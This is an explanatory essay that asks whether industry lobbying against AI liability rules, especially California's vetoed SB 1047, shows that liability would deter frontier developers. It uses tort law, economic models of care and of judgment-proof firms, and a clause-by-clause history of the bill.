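# What industry lobbying against AI liability rules reveals about deterrence

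## The argument from lobbying and the law it rests on

AI liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. Legislators in several places have tried to shift more of that cost to the companies that build the systems, and developers, investors and trade associations have fought them. The European Commission withdrew one such proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The loudest fight was over SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It would have applied to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer that broke the bill's safety rules could have been liable if its model then caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September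 29, 2024.

AI liability rules serve partly to compensate victims and partly to deter companies, that is, to change what they do (their safeguards, what they release, or when) because they might have to pay for harm. There is little direct evidence on whether liability deters frontier developers, so some observers have looked to the lobbying. They reason that companies would not fight liability so hard unless they expected to have to pay, and that having to pay would change their behavior.

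### The argument as its supporters put it

In its popular form, the argument is that a company that thought catastrophe impossible would lose nothing by accepting liability for it, because it would never expect to pay. A company that refuses liability must therefore think catastrophe is possible.

Wiener came close to making this argument in an interview with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024). He said some opponents dismissed the danger as "all science fiction" and then protested that they could not possibly be liable if the catastrophes happened. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund who helped shape the bill, made a related case for liability to Luisa Rodriguez of The 80,000 Hours Podcast. He liked liability because "if the risks do not manifest, then the companies aren't liable". On this view, a sceptic about AI risk should expect liability to cost companies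 less than any other regulation.

The opponents Wiener had in mind did exist. Calvin mentioned Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who called many of the risks science fiction. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. But a person can think a disaster highly unlikely and still object to being liable for it, since even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 million bill has an expected cost of $500,000. Wiener was also describing a group, and if one opponent says the risk is fiction and another says the liability is ruinous, neither has contradicted himself.

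Rodriguez immediately objected, telling Calvin that it felt "kind of dismissive" to say that the bill cost nothing if the risks were not real. The bill did more than impose liability, and even a company certain that its model was harmless would have had to pay for outside audits. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later summarized it, the bill would have required safety protocols before training, a means of shutting models down, and risk assessments and safeguards subject to outside audit. It would also have set up a new state board and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

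Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center and an early critic of the bill, gave a more interesting reply in Labenz's August 2024 podcast discussion, *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. He worried about the liability itself, even if AI progress stalled. After a cyberattack, investigators might learn which model the attacker had used but not what the attacker had asked it. Ball thought an ambitious prosecutor would bring the case anyway, and that one judge's poor opinion could set the standard for the country. A developer could therefore fear liability without expecting to cause a catastrophe, because courts make mistakes. Ball was a policy analyst, not a developer, so his reply shows that this fear is coherent but not that OpenAI or Meta had it.

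### How liability is supposed to produce care

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods, mixes the two. A manufacturer is strictly liable for an item that left the factory with a flaw, but many American courts apply a test close to negligence when the complaint is about the design or a missing warning. Wiener told Piper that he had rejected strict liability. His final bill used the phrase "reasonable care", and in a Lawfare discussion of the veto, Alan Rozenshtein suggested that it amounted to a statutory negligence or products liability regime, with the government as enforcer.

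In ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs, the injured person brings the claim. A statute can add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute, or it can leave enforcement to public officials. Under SB 1047, only California's Attorney General could sue.

A company that loses in court may owe damages, civil penalties, or both. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish especially bad conduct. Civil penalties are paid to the state for breaking a rule. They don't require a victim, so a legislature can use them for pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against a company that breaks safety rules before any harm has occurred. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* put the bill's penalty for a first violation after harm at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 percent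 for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the first penalty would be $10 million, which is small compared with a harm of $500 million. Most of the financial threat therefore had to come from damages.

Liability can give a company a financial reason to be more careful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 million of harm, and another month of testing would halve that chance at a cost of $2 million. The testing is worth doing because it reduces expected harm by $2.5 million, but a developer that never pays for harm has no financial reason to do it. Strict liability gives the developer a reason, since the testing would cut the damages it expects to pay by $2.5 million. Negligence does too, provided a court would find it unreasonable to skip the testing, because a developer that tests avoids liability altogether.

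Once the developer has tested, it still expects to pay $2.5 million under strict liability but nothing under negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil based his case for strict liability on this difference in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He argued that nobody yet knows how to make frontier systems reliably safe, and that it is very hard to prove that a developer should have taken a precaution nobody had thought of. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for such precautions, because they pay for the harm either way.

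Weil also described the main limit on this mechanism. A company is judgment-proof when the damages exceed what its assets and insurance can cover. If the developer in the example has only $100 million to lose, the extra month saves it $500,000 under strict liability, so it will not spend $2 million on that month. Weil wanted punitive damages and compulsory insurance for this reason. Liability is binding when it is large and likely enough to change a company's decisions, and not only its costs.

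Negligence law existed before SB 1047, which complicates the argument from lobbying. Wiener told Piper that anybody could already sue a developer under tort law, and that this exposure was "much, much broader" than anything in the bill. Marcus reports in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan took a similar view, that on liability the bill mostly clarified what was probably already true. Ball disagreed, saying in the Labenz discussion that courts have made it hard to win negligence cases against software makers and that the bill would have turned an open question into a certainty. Calvin granted that few such suits had succeeded, but answered that a disclaimer in a software licence binds the user who accepts it, not a bank that the user then hacks. He added that after a large enough disaster courts tend to find someone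 responsible, as they did with Purdue Pharma over opioids.

The dispute affects what the lobbying can reveal, because a company that opposes a bill is reacting to the change the bill would make. If Ball was right that the bill would have changed liability a lot, that change could explain a good part of the opposition, but if Wiener was right that it would have changed little, the opposition needs another explanation. The companies may not have known the law, since Calvin thought many people in the industry believed that tort law did not apply to them. Unless they were mistaken in this way, Wiener could not comfortably hold both that the bill added almost no liability and that its opponents revealed something damaging about themselves by fearing the liability it added.

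### Four steps from opposition to deterrence

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The company opposed the rule.
2. It opposed the rule because of the liability, and not because of something else in the package.
3. It minded the liability because it expected to pay for harm.
4. Expecting to pay would change its safeguards, what it releases, or when.

If all four hold, the rule would deter. But any one of them can fail while the others stand.

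The industry did not even have a single view of SB 1047 from which to infer anything. Many people read Anthropic's first letter on the bill as opposition, but by Calvin's account the company was neutral and was offering support in return for amendments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it.

A company that did oppose the bill may have objected to something other than liability. OpenAI insisted that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI (Fortune, 2024). Google warned in a letter that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI (quoted in Local News Matters). The wording doesn't show whether either objection was sincere or a cover for fear of damages.

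Even if the company was objecting to the liability, it may not have expected to pay for harm in the sense the argument needs. It may have feared Ball's ambitious prosecutor, or the legal fees of a case it would win. Critics of the bill also told Fortune that developers feared being liable for what customers did with their models. A developer with that fear does expect to pay, but for conduct it may have little power to prevent except by withholding the model.

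A company can also expect to pay without changing its behavior. Wiener and Calvin both insisted that the bill required developers to do only what they had already promised. If the companies were keeping those promises, a legal duty to keep them would have changed little. A judgment-proof company might also carry on as before, but because it could not pay the damages in full.

There is some evidence that liability does change what companies do. In Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, an interviewer suggested to Wiener that companies were already limiting their models for fear of liability. Wiener replied, sensibly, that no one knew exactly what the companies were doing. Critics of the bill also predicted that it would change behaviour. Piper reported that open-source developers worried Meta would become less willing to release its Llama models, which anyone can download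 and modify. Withholding a model for fear of liability is deterrence, even if the result is unwelcome. However, opponents of a bill have a strong incentive to predict that it will block something valuable.

If a reader accepts that a company opposed a rule, and gives each of the other three premises a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 34 percent. This doesn't prove that liability fails to deter, and liability might well deter companies that never lobbied.

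### Why lobbying is a noisy choice

The argument uses a method economists call revealed preference, which infers what people believe and value from choices that require them to give something up. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study consumers. A homeowner who pays $2,000 a year for fire insurance shows that the coverage is worth at least that much to her, and shows it more convincingly than a survey answer could. The inference works because she spends her own money on a known thing at a known price, and could have kept the money.

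Lobbying meets these conditions poorly. A bill may combine audits with liability, and a company can't accept one and reject the other, though it can ask for amendments. Lobbying is also too cheap to reveal much. A letter to a senator takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, so sending one shows only that the company expects the bill to cost it more than the lawyer's fee. Even an expensive campaign would reveal only the total cost the company expects, not what makes up that cost.

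Some of the opposition to SB 1047 may not have been about what the bill would do. Calvin thought that many opponents cared less about its details than about it being a first step, and wanted to "slam the door shut" on regulating models before other states joined in. Others objected to provisions the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists false claims about the text, including that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. A company that believed this had reason to object regardless of what it thought about catastrophes.

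Several ordinary motives would have produced the same letters. A company may fear nuisance suits, weak claims that people bring because settling costs the defendant less than fighting. This fits SB 1047 poorly, since the bill gave private citizens no right to sue, as Marcus pointed out in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*. A company may also fear for its reputation, which an accusation can damage even if the company pays nothing. It may dislike the cost of compliance, which Calvin guessed at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a model. Or its trade association may routinely oppose new liability, whatever the product or risk.

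Of these, routine opposition weakens the inference most. Mowshowitz complained in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that critics used similar rhetoric whatever a bill said, and he took this as a sign that their business model could not cope with the underlying risks. He may be right, but an objection that stays the same whatever the text says carries almost no information about any particular clause. Suppose that 95 percent of companies facing binding liability would oppose a bill, and that 80 percent of companies not facing it would also oppose the bill. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that a company is opposed should move from 50 percent to about 54. The observer would learn far more from a company that objected to a bill with a liability clause and accepted the same bill without one.

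## Separating expected cost from deterrence

A company deciding whether to fight a bill adds up everything the bill would cost it, but it decides whether to install a safeguard based on how much money the safeguard would save. A bill can be very expensive for a company without changing how much a safeguard would save, so opposition is an uncertain guide to deterrence.

### What goes into the stake

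A company's stake in a proposed rule is the total amount it expects the rule to cost it:

**stake = expected damages + added safeguards + legal defense + lost reputation + compliance − gain from burdening rivals**

Each term includes only what the rule would change. If victims could already win the same damages under tort law, those damages are not part of the stake. "Compliance" means audits, filings and staff time, while "safeguards" are measures that make the product safer. The last term is subtracted because a rule that hurts competitors more than it hurts the company can bring the company customers or let it charge more.

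A company should be willing to spend more on lobbying when its stake is larger. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, used each firm's gain or loss from a regulation to predict how much the firm would pay to obtain or block it. The source of the loss doesn't matter for this prediction, so a company should be willing to spend as much to avoid a dollar of audit fees as to avoid a dollar of damages.

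Safeguards depend on the marginal incentive, which is how much a company's expected liability falls when it takes more care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard model. The efficient level of care minimizes *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss an accident would cause. A company that must pay for the whole loss minimizes the same sum, so it keeps spending on care until another dollar would reduce expected damages by less than a dollar. A cost that does not vary with *x* does not affect this choice, however large it is.

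### Three companies under one law

Suppose a new law makes AI developers strictly liable for harm they previously paid nothing for. A product has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a safeguard would cut that chance to 1 percent. The developer's expected damages are $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it, so the law creates an incentive of $10 million a year to add the safeguard.

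The safeguard would cost company A $40 million a year and save it $10 million, so A skips it and pays an expected $20 million in damages.

Company B has the same product but can install the safeguard for $5 million. It does so, and its expected cost is $15 million, made up of $5 million for the safeguard and $10 million in expected damages from the remaining risk.

Company C has a harmless product, but the law leads people to file thirty weak suits against it each year. Each suit costs C $0.5 million to resolve, whatever precautions the company takes, so C also pays $15 million a year.

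B and C have equal reason to oppose the law, but only B becomes more careful. A has the most reason to oppose it but takes no more care than before. A's choice is reasonable, because spending $40 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm would be a waste. The law would still compensate A's victims.

A might also change its behavior by withdrawing the product. If the product earns less than $20 million a year before damages, A loses money by keeping it on sale. Withdrawing it because of expected damages is deterrence. The whole burden matters to this decision because leaving the market avoids all of it. Strong opposition is therefore some evidence about whether barely profitable products will stay on the market, but much weaker evidence about a product that earns $500 million a year.

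Weak suits can also push products off the market. Stone and Miceli (2013), in *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence*, ask whether such suits might do some good by leading people to limit the scale of risky activities. They might, if people would otherwise do too much of the activity. But C's product is harmless, and thirty weak suits would drive it off the market if it earned less than $15 million.

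### Care the company would have taken anyway

B's safeguard counts as deterrence only if B would not have installed it without the law. Existing tort law may already have given B enough reason to install it. Suppose victims could already recover damages in 80 percent of cases. The safeguard would save B $8 million a year, so B would already have it, and B's total cost would be $13 million. A bill that made recovery certain would raise that total by $2 million, to $15 million. B would therefore have a reason to oppose the bill, even though the bill would not lead B to take any more care.

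If victims could recover in only 30 percent of cases, the safeguard would save B $3 million, so B would go without it and pay an expected $6 million. The bill would then cost B $9 million and lead it to install the safeguard. Opposition is the strongest evidence of deterrence when companies differ only in how exposed they already are, because the companies with more to lose from the bill are also the ones whose conduct it is more likely to change. The disagreement between Ball and Wiener over existing tort law therefore bears on how much SB 1047 would have deterred, as well as on why companies opposed it.

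Customers can have the same effect as tort law. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) reviews economic models of accidents and finds that liability generally matters less when the victims are the company's own customers, who can pay less for an unsafe product or stop buying it. Suppose an accident would cost B $600 million in lost business. The safeguard would save B an expected $6 million a year in lost business, so B would pay $5 million for it even without the law. The law would then add $10 million a year in expected damages without making B more careful.

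This objection is weaker for the disasters that SB 1047 covered. A cyberattack on a power grid mostly hurts people who never bought anything from the AI developer, and Trout expects liability to account for more of the deterrence when the victims are not customers.

### The same companies under negligence

Now suppose the law imposed liability for negligence instead. Shavell's model assumes that courts set the standard of care at the efficient level, requiring the safeguards that are worth their cost. A's safeguard costs $40 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a court would not fault A for skipping it. A takes the same care as it did under strict liability but pays no damages, so its stake falls from $20 million to zero.

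A court would expect B to install its $5 million safeguard. B expects to pay $20 million in damages if it skips the safeguard, but owes nothing if it installs it, even if the accident happens. B therefore installs the safeguard, as it did under strict liability, but its expected cost falls from $15 million to $5 million. Because the safeguard now removes all of B's liability instead of half, B's incentive to install it doubles from $10 million to $20 million.

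Moving from strict liability to negligence therefore removes a $30 million reason to oppose the law without changing any safeguards. Someone who measured deterrence by how much companies complain would conclude that the amended law had lost most of its deterrent effect. The amendment does affect whether companies withdraw harmful products. A no longer has any reason to drop a product that earns $12 million a year while causing an expected $20 million of harm. Shavell notes that under negligence, companies that take due care don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they may do too much of a risky activity.

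Real courts also make mistakes. If there were a 1 in 4 chance that a court would wrongly blame A for skipping its safeguard, A would expect to pay $5 million. That would give A a reason to oppose the law, but not to spend $40 million on the safeguard. A developer that fears Ball's ambitious prosecutor is in roughly this position.

Courts can also err in the company's favor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that AI's complexity can make the facts too unclear for a victim to prove negligence, and therefore treats liability without proof of fault as a viable alternative. If victims could prove B's failure in fewer than one case in four, B would expect to pay less than $5 million for skipping the safeguard, and would skip it.

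### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The calculations so far assume that the company is not judgment-proof. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof company ignores any liability above its assets.

Suppose a frontier developer has assets of $50 billion and no insurance, and its model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the developer would not buy it, even under strict liability.

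This developer's stake is still $50 million a year, as much as those of A, B and C combined. It could fight the law hard and sincerely expect to pay while facing only a tenth of the incentive the harm would justify.

Trout notes that this limit matters to a company with large assets only in a catastrophe. Smaller companies reach it much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem among sellers of AI legal help, many of which are early-stage companies with little money.

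Shavell also showed that as a company's assets shrink, deterrence weakens sooner under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts company B's risk of having to pay by one percentage point, so B will spend $5 million on it only if it has at least $500 million to lose. Under negligence, the safeguard removes the whole 2 percent risk, so $250 million is enough. With $300 million in assets, B would buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability, even though strict liability would cost it more.

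A company near bankruptcy gets some of its care for free, because the money it spends on care is money it could otherwise have lost to victims. Trout credits this point to T. Randolph Beard, but adds that the effect is small when accidents are unlikely, as they are here. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) likewise treats the comparison between negligence and strict liability as depending on whether care costs money or only effort.

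The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. A company that can't pay for the full harm has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that others would otherwise bear. If anyone would sell the developer $500 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $500 million a year, ten times what the developer expects to pay without insurance. The developer should therefore object far more to an insurance requirement than to liability itself.

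Whether that requirement would make the developer more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe its care. If the insurer can observe the $100 million safeguard and lower the premium to match, the safeguard saves $250 million a year and the developer buys it. If the insurer can't observe care, then in Shavell's model a fully insured company takes no care at all, which is worse than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can also keep companies with few assets out of activities they should be allowed to pursue.

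### Why companies pay to settle weak suits

Company C pays $0.5 million to people who have almost no chance of winning in court. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, explain why a company might do this. In their example, filing a claim costs the plaintiff $25. Going to trial would cost another $100 for a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. The expected gain is only $10, so the plaintiff would never go to trial, and the defendant knows it. But if the defendant ignores the claim, it loses the full $1,000 by default, and defending itself costs $200. It is therefore better off paying any settlement below $200.

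Strong claims settle for more, but defense costs still raise the amount a defendant will pay. If the plaintiff in the example had a 70 percent chance of winning and was willing to go to trial, the defendant would pay up to $900, which is the $700 expected judgment plus the $200 cost of defending itself. A company that complains about the cost of litigation may therefore also be facing claims with merit.

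Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, doubts that this accounts for all weak suits, because defendants often have to spend very little before the plaintiff has to spend money too. In his model, the defendant pays because it can't tell weak claims from strong ones. If it refuses every settlement, plaintiffs with weak claims drop out, but those with strong claims take it to trial. In the model, the defendant also offers less as the share of weak claims rises, so plaintiffs with strong claims go to trial more often.

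The two models suggest different remedies. The nuisance suits in Rosenberg and Shavell's model would disappear if the loser had to pay the winner's legal costs, because the defendant could then defend itself for free. In Bebchuk's model, letting the defendant find out early how badly the plaintiff was hurt would help more.

Rosenberg and Shavell also give a reason to doubt that weak suits would cost a large AI developer as much as they cost company C. Defendants who face many similar claims can prepare one defense and reuse it. Suppose $0.4 million of the $0.5 million C spends on each suit pays for the same expert evidence about the same model. C would need to buy that evidence only once, so thirty suits would cost it $3.4 million instead of $15 million. C could also refuse to settle the first few suits, so that later plaintiffs would expect it to contest theirs.

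The nuisance explanation is therefore most convincing when the suits depend on different facts and private plaintiffs can bring them. SB 1047 did not allow private plaintiffs to sue. The explanation also requires the number of suits to be unrelated to safety. If weak claims tend to follow real accidents, a safeguard that prevents accidents will also prevent some weak claims, and part of C's $15 million would give it a reason to be careful.

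### Companies that gain from a costly rule

A rule can raise a company's profits even if the company has to pay to comply. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, describe a large firm that competes with many small ones. If a product standard or regulation raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the large firm can charge more. The large firm's profit increases if, at its existing level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost.

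Suppose company B sells 100 million subscriptions a year, so that the $15 million it bears under strict liability comes to 15 cents per subscription. If the law burdens its rivals more heavily and the market price rises by 20 cents, B collects an extra $20 million and comes out $5 million ahead, provided its sales hold steady. B should then support the law. The law would still deter B, which would install the safeguard because it costs $5 million and saves $10 million. A company's support for a bill therefore doesn't show that the bill would fail to deter.

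Damages are a poor way to burden small rivals, however, because small companies often have too few assets to pay a large judgment. A competitor with $50 million in assets and B's original 2 percent risk would expect to pay at most $1 million a year. Audits and reporting duties cost small companies proportionally more, since much of the expense doesn't depend on size. A large developer that wanted to hold back competitors would therefore tend to welcome audits and resist damages. SB 1047 would have given such a developer limited help against small companies because of the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs.

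This motive is hard to prove. Salop and colleagues acknowledged in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence that it alone explained any regulation. They also pointed out that a rule can benefit both consumers and one group of producers.

### What lobbying expenditure reveals

The amount a company spends on lobbying is more informative than the fact that it objected. If it spends $1 million to cut a bill's chances of passing by five percentage points, it must expect the bill to cost it at least $20 million, because 5 percent of any smaller cost would be less than $1 million.

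The company that spends the most on lobbying may still be one that would not change its conduct under liability. Cutting the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points is worth $1 million to company A and $0.75 million to B or C. If a campaign to do that cost $0.9 million, only A would pay for it, and A is the company that would go without the safeguard even if the bill passed.

The minimum stake depends on how much the company thinks it can influence the outcome. If $1 million bought only one percentage point, the same spending would imply a stake of at least $100 million. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that the US Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. It estimated that a group lobbying alone would have needed to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points,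 which is worthwhile only if the group has at least $250 million at stake. It also estimated that the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group and that the average return on lobbying was 137 to 152 percent.

These estimates suggest that lobbying budgets can be tiny compared with the sums at stake. But Kang could see only each group's total spending, not what it spent on each policy. To divide the total, Kang assumed that groups lobby until another dollar of spending would gain them less than a dollar. The estimated stakes therefore depend partly on the assumption that spending reflects stakes, so they can't be used to confirm it.

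Opponents may also get more for their money than supporters. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that firms expecting to lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain. Lobbying by both sides combined cut the bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points. If lobbying against a bill is more effective than lobbying for it, an opponent needs less at stake to justify spending the same amount.

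emLab also found diminishing returns. If a company's first $1 million buys five points and its second buys only two, the decision to spend the second million implies a stake of at least $50 million. Low spending doesn't imply a low stake, since a company can leave the lobbying to its trade association and enjoy the result.

### How far opposition should move an observer

Economists have also studied lobbying as a signal to legislators. In these models, a lobby group knows something the legislator doesn't, and lobbying costs money. In a separating equilibrium, groups with different information behave differently, so the legislator can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all behave the same, and the legislator learns nothing.

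Potters and van Winden published an influential model of this kind in 1992. They found only these two outcomes when lobbying was moderately costly and the legislator already favored the group's preferred policy. In *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014) proved that a semi-separating equilibrium also exists under those conditions. In this equilibrium, groups with different information sometimes behave alike, so lobbying is informative but not conclusive.

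If a company has a 95 percent chance of opposing a bill when liability would change its conduct, and an 80 percent chance when it wouldn't, the two cases are close to pooling. By Bayes' rule, one company's opposition multiplies the odds that liability would change its conduct by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. An observer who starts at even odds should therefore move to about 54 percent. If four companies opposed the bill and each had decided independently, the observer should move to about 67 percent. But companies that share a trade association, or even a law firm, don't decide independently, so their combined opposition should move the observer less.

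On the same assumptions, a company's silence is much more informative than its opposition. A company has a 5 percent chance of staying quiet if liability would change its conduct and a 20 percent chance if it would not, so silence should lower the observer's estimate that liability would change its conduct from 50 percent to 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but silence will be more informative whenever nearly all companies oppose nearly every proposed rule. This difference disappears if companies stay quiet for other reasons, such as expecting to gain from a rule that burdens their rivals.

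An observer can learn more from amendments than from letters. Suppose a legislature deletes the liability clause and leaves the rest of the bill alone. If 60 percent of the companies whose conduct liability would have changed then drop their opposition, and only 20 percent of the others do, an observer who saw a 50 percent chance that liability would have changed a company's conduct should raise it to 75 percent when that company drops its opposition. But A and C would be just as relieved as B by the deletion. The observer can therefore tell companies that object to liability from those that object to audits, but can't tell whose conduct liability would have changed.

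A conditional liability shield distinguishes A from B. Suppose a legislature keeps strict liability but protects any company that installs the safeguard. B would accept, because it would pay $5 million to avoid a $15 million burden. A would refuse, because it would pay $40 million to avoid only $20 million. C would want the shield only if it stopped weak suits before C had to pay for a defense. But a company that had already installed the safeguard would also accept the shield, so acceptance alone doesn't prove that the law changed anything.

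The table shows what each explanation predicts. Several can be true of the same company, and the first two differ mainly in how they predict a company will respond to a conditional shield.

| Explanation | Who opposes | Clauses they object to | Amendments that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability would make the company more careful (company B) | Developers that could reduce a large risk cheaply | Damages, especially under strict liability | A shield for companies that install the safeguard; a reasonable-care standard removes most of the objection |
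| The company would pay damages but add no safeguards (company A) | Developers whose remaining risks are expensive to reduce | Strict liability | A reasonable-care standard or a low cap on damages, but not a shield that requires the expensive safeguard |
| The harm would exceed the company's assets | Developers whose worst accidents would bankrupt them, and their investors | Compulsory insurance; liability for parent companies or shareholders | Removing those clauses; a cap on damages helps only if it is below the company's assets |
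| Weak suits (company C) | Companies with many possible plaintiffs | A private right of action; vague standards that make weak claims hard to dismiss | Enforcement by public officials only; making the loser pay legal costs |
| Compliance costs | Developers only just large enough for the rule to cover them | Audits, filings and reporting | Simpler requirements or a higher size threshold; removing liability does not help |
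| Reputation | Companies that depend on public trust | Public incident reports and findings of fault | Confidential reporting |
| Burdening rivals | Smaller developers, while larger ones support the rule | Duties with high fixed costs | Exemptions for small developers, which may cost the rule its larger supporters |
| Routine opposition | Trade associations, whatever the product | Nearly all of them, in similar words each time | None short of dropping the bill |

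## Which parts of California's SB 1047 companies opposed

A company may oppose a bill because it fears damages or because it dislikes audits. Telling which requires matching each complaint to a clause of the bill. For SB 1047, it also requires checking when each complaint was made, because the legislature amended the bill several times between February and August 2024, and some complaints were true of one version but not the next.

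### The bill from March to August

The March 20 version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly ten times the computing behind the largest models of the time, and any model likely to perform as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model had a dangerous capability, which the bill called a "positive safety determination". If the developer could, it certified this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could still train the model but needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. A new Frontier Model Division would review the certificates, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations.

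Amendments in April renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and expressly authorized punitive damages. By June the bill applied only to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the exemption, so that every covered model would need the safeguards, and requiring outside audits. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), followed further amendments in August.

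| Clause | March | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; large fine-tuned versions at any price | Same, but fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million |
| Standard | Ruling out dangerous capabilities, or adopting safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
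| Shutdown | The model and all copies and derivatives | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a new Board of Frontier Models | The Board, without the Division |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | The same | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
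| Damages | Yes | Yes, including punitive damages | Yes, including punitive damages |

The final text required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. A catch-all clause added other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

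The bill would have required developers to test for these dangers, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The California Legislature called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court but would not have guaranteed a win.

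### Who could sue

The final bill gave injured people no right to sue under it. The Attorney General could seek penalties, damages and court orders. The only private parties who could sue were employees whom a developer had silenced or punished for reporting a danger, and they could seek only a court order.

The bill also left other law unchanged, so victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim whether or not the Attorney General sued. It voided contract terms that waived liability under the bill or passed it to customers. It also required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer set up to avoid liability, and to hold its affiliated companies liable too.

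The $500 million threshold would have protected developers less than it seemed to. It defined the disasters a developer had to guard against, but the penalty clause covered any violation that caused death, injury or harm to property, with no minimum amount. On that wording, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty over a fairly small loss if it resulted from a developer's failure to guard against a disaster above the threshold.

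### What the letters objected to

Some large opponents did not complain about liability. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on August 21 that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. It objected to California agencies enforcing safety protocols, but not to the protocols themselves. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), also complained that the bill would duplicate federal work and burden open-source software and small businesses.

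OpenAI's argument for federal rules is hard to interpret, because a company could have written this letter whether it sincerely wanted a single national rulebook or wanted no liability anywhere. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed, describing them as backing the US AI Safety Institute, widening access to AI research and supporting AI education. By that description, none of them would have made developers liable for harm.

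Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to standards "that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Local News Matters reported that Meta also argued developers would release fewer downloadable ("open-weight") models, such as its own Llama, if they feared being held responsible for every use of them.

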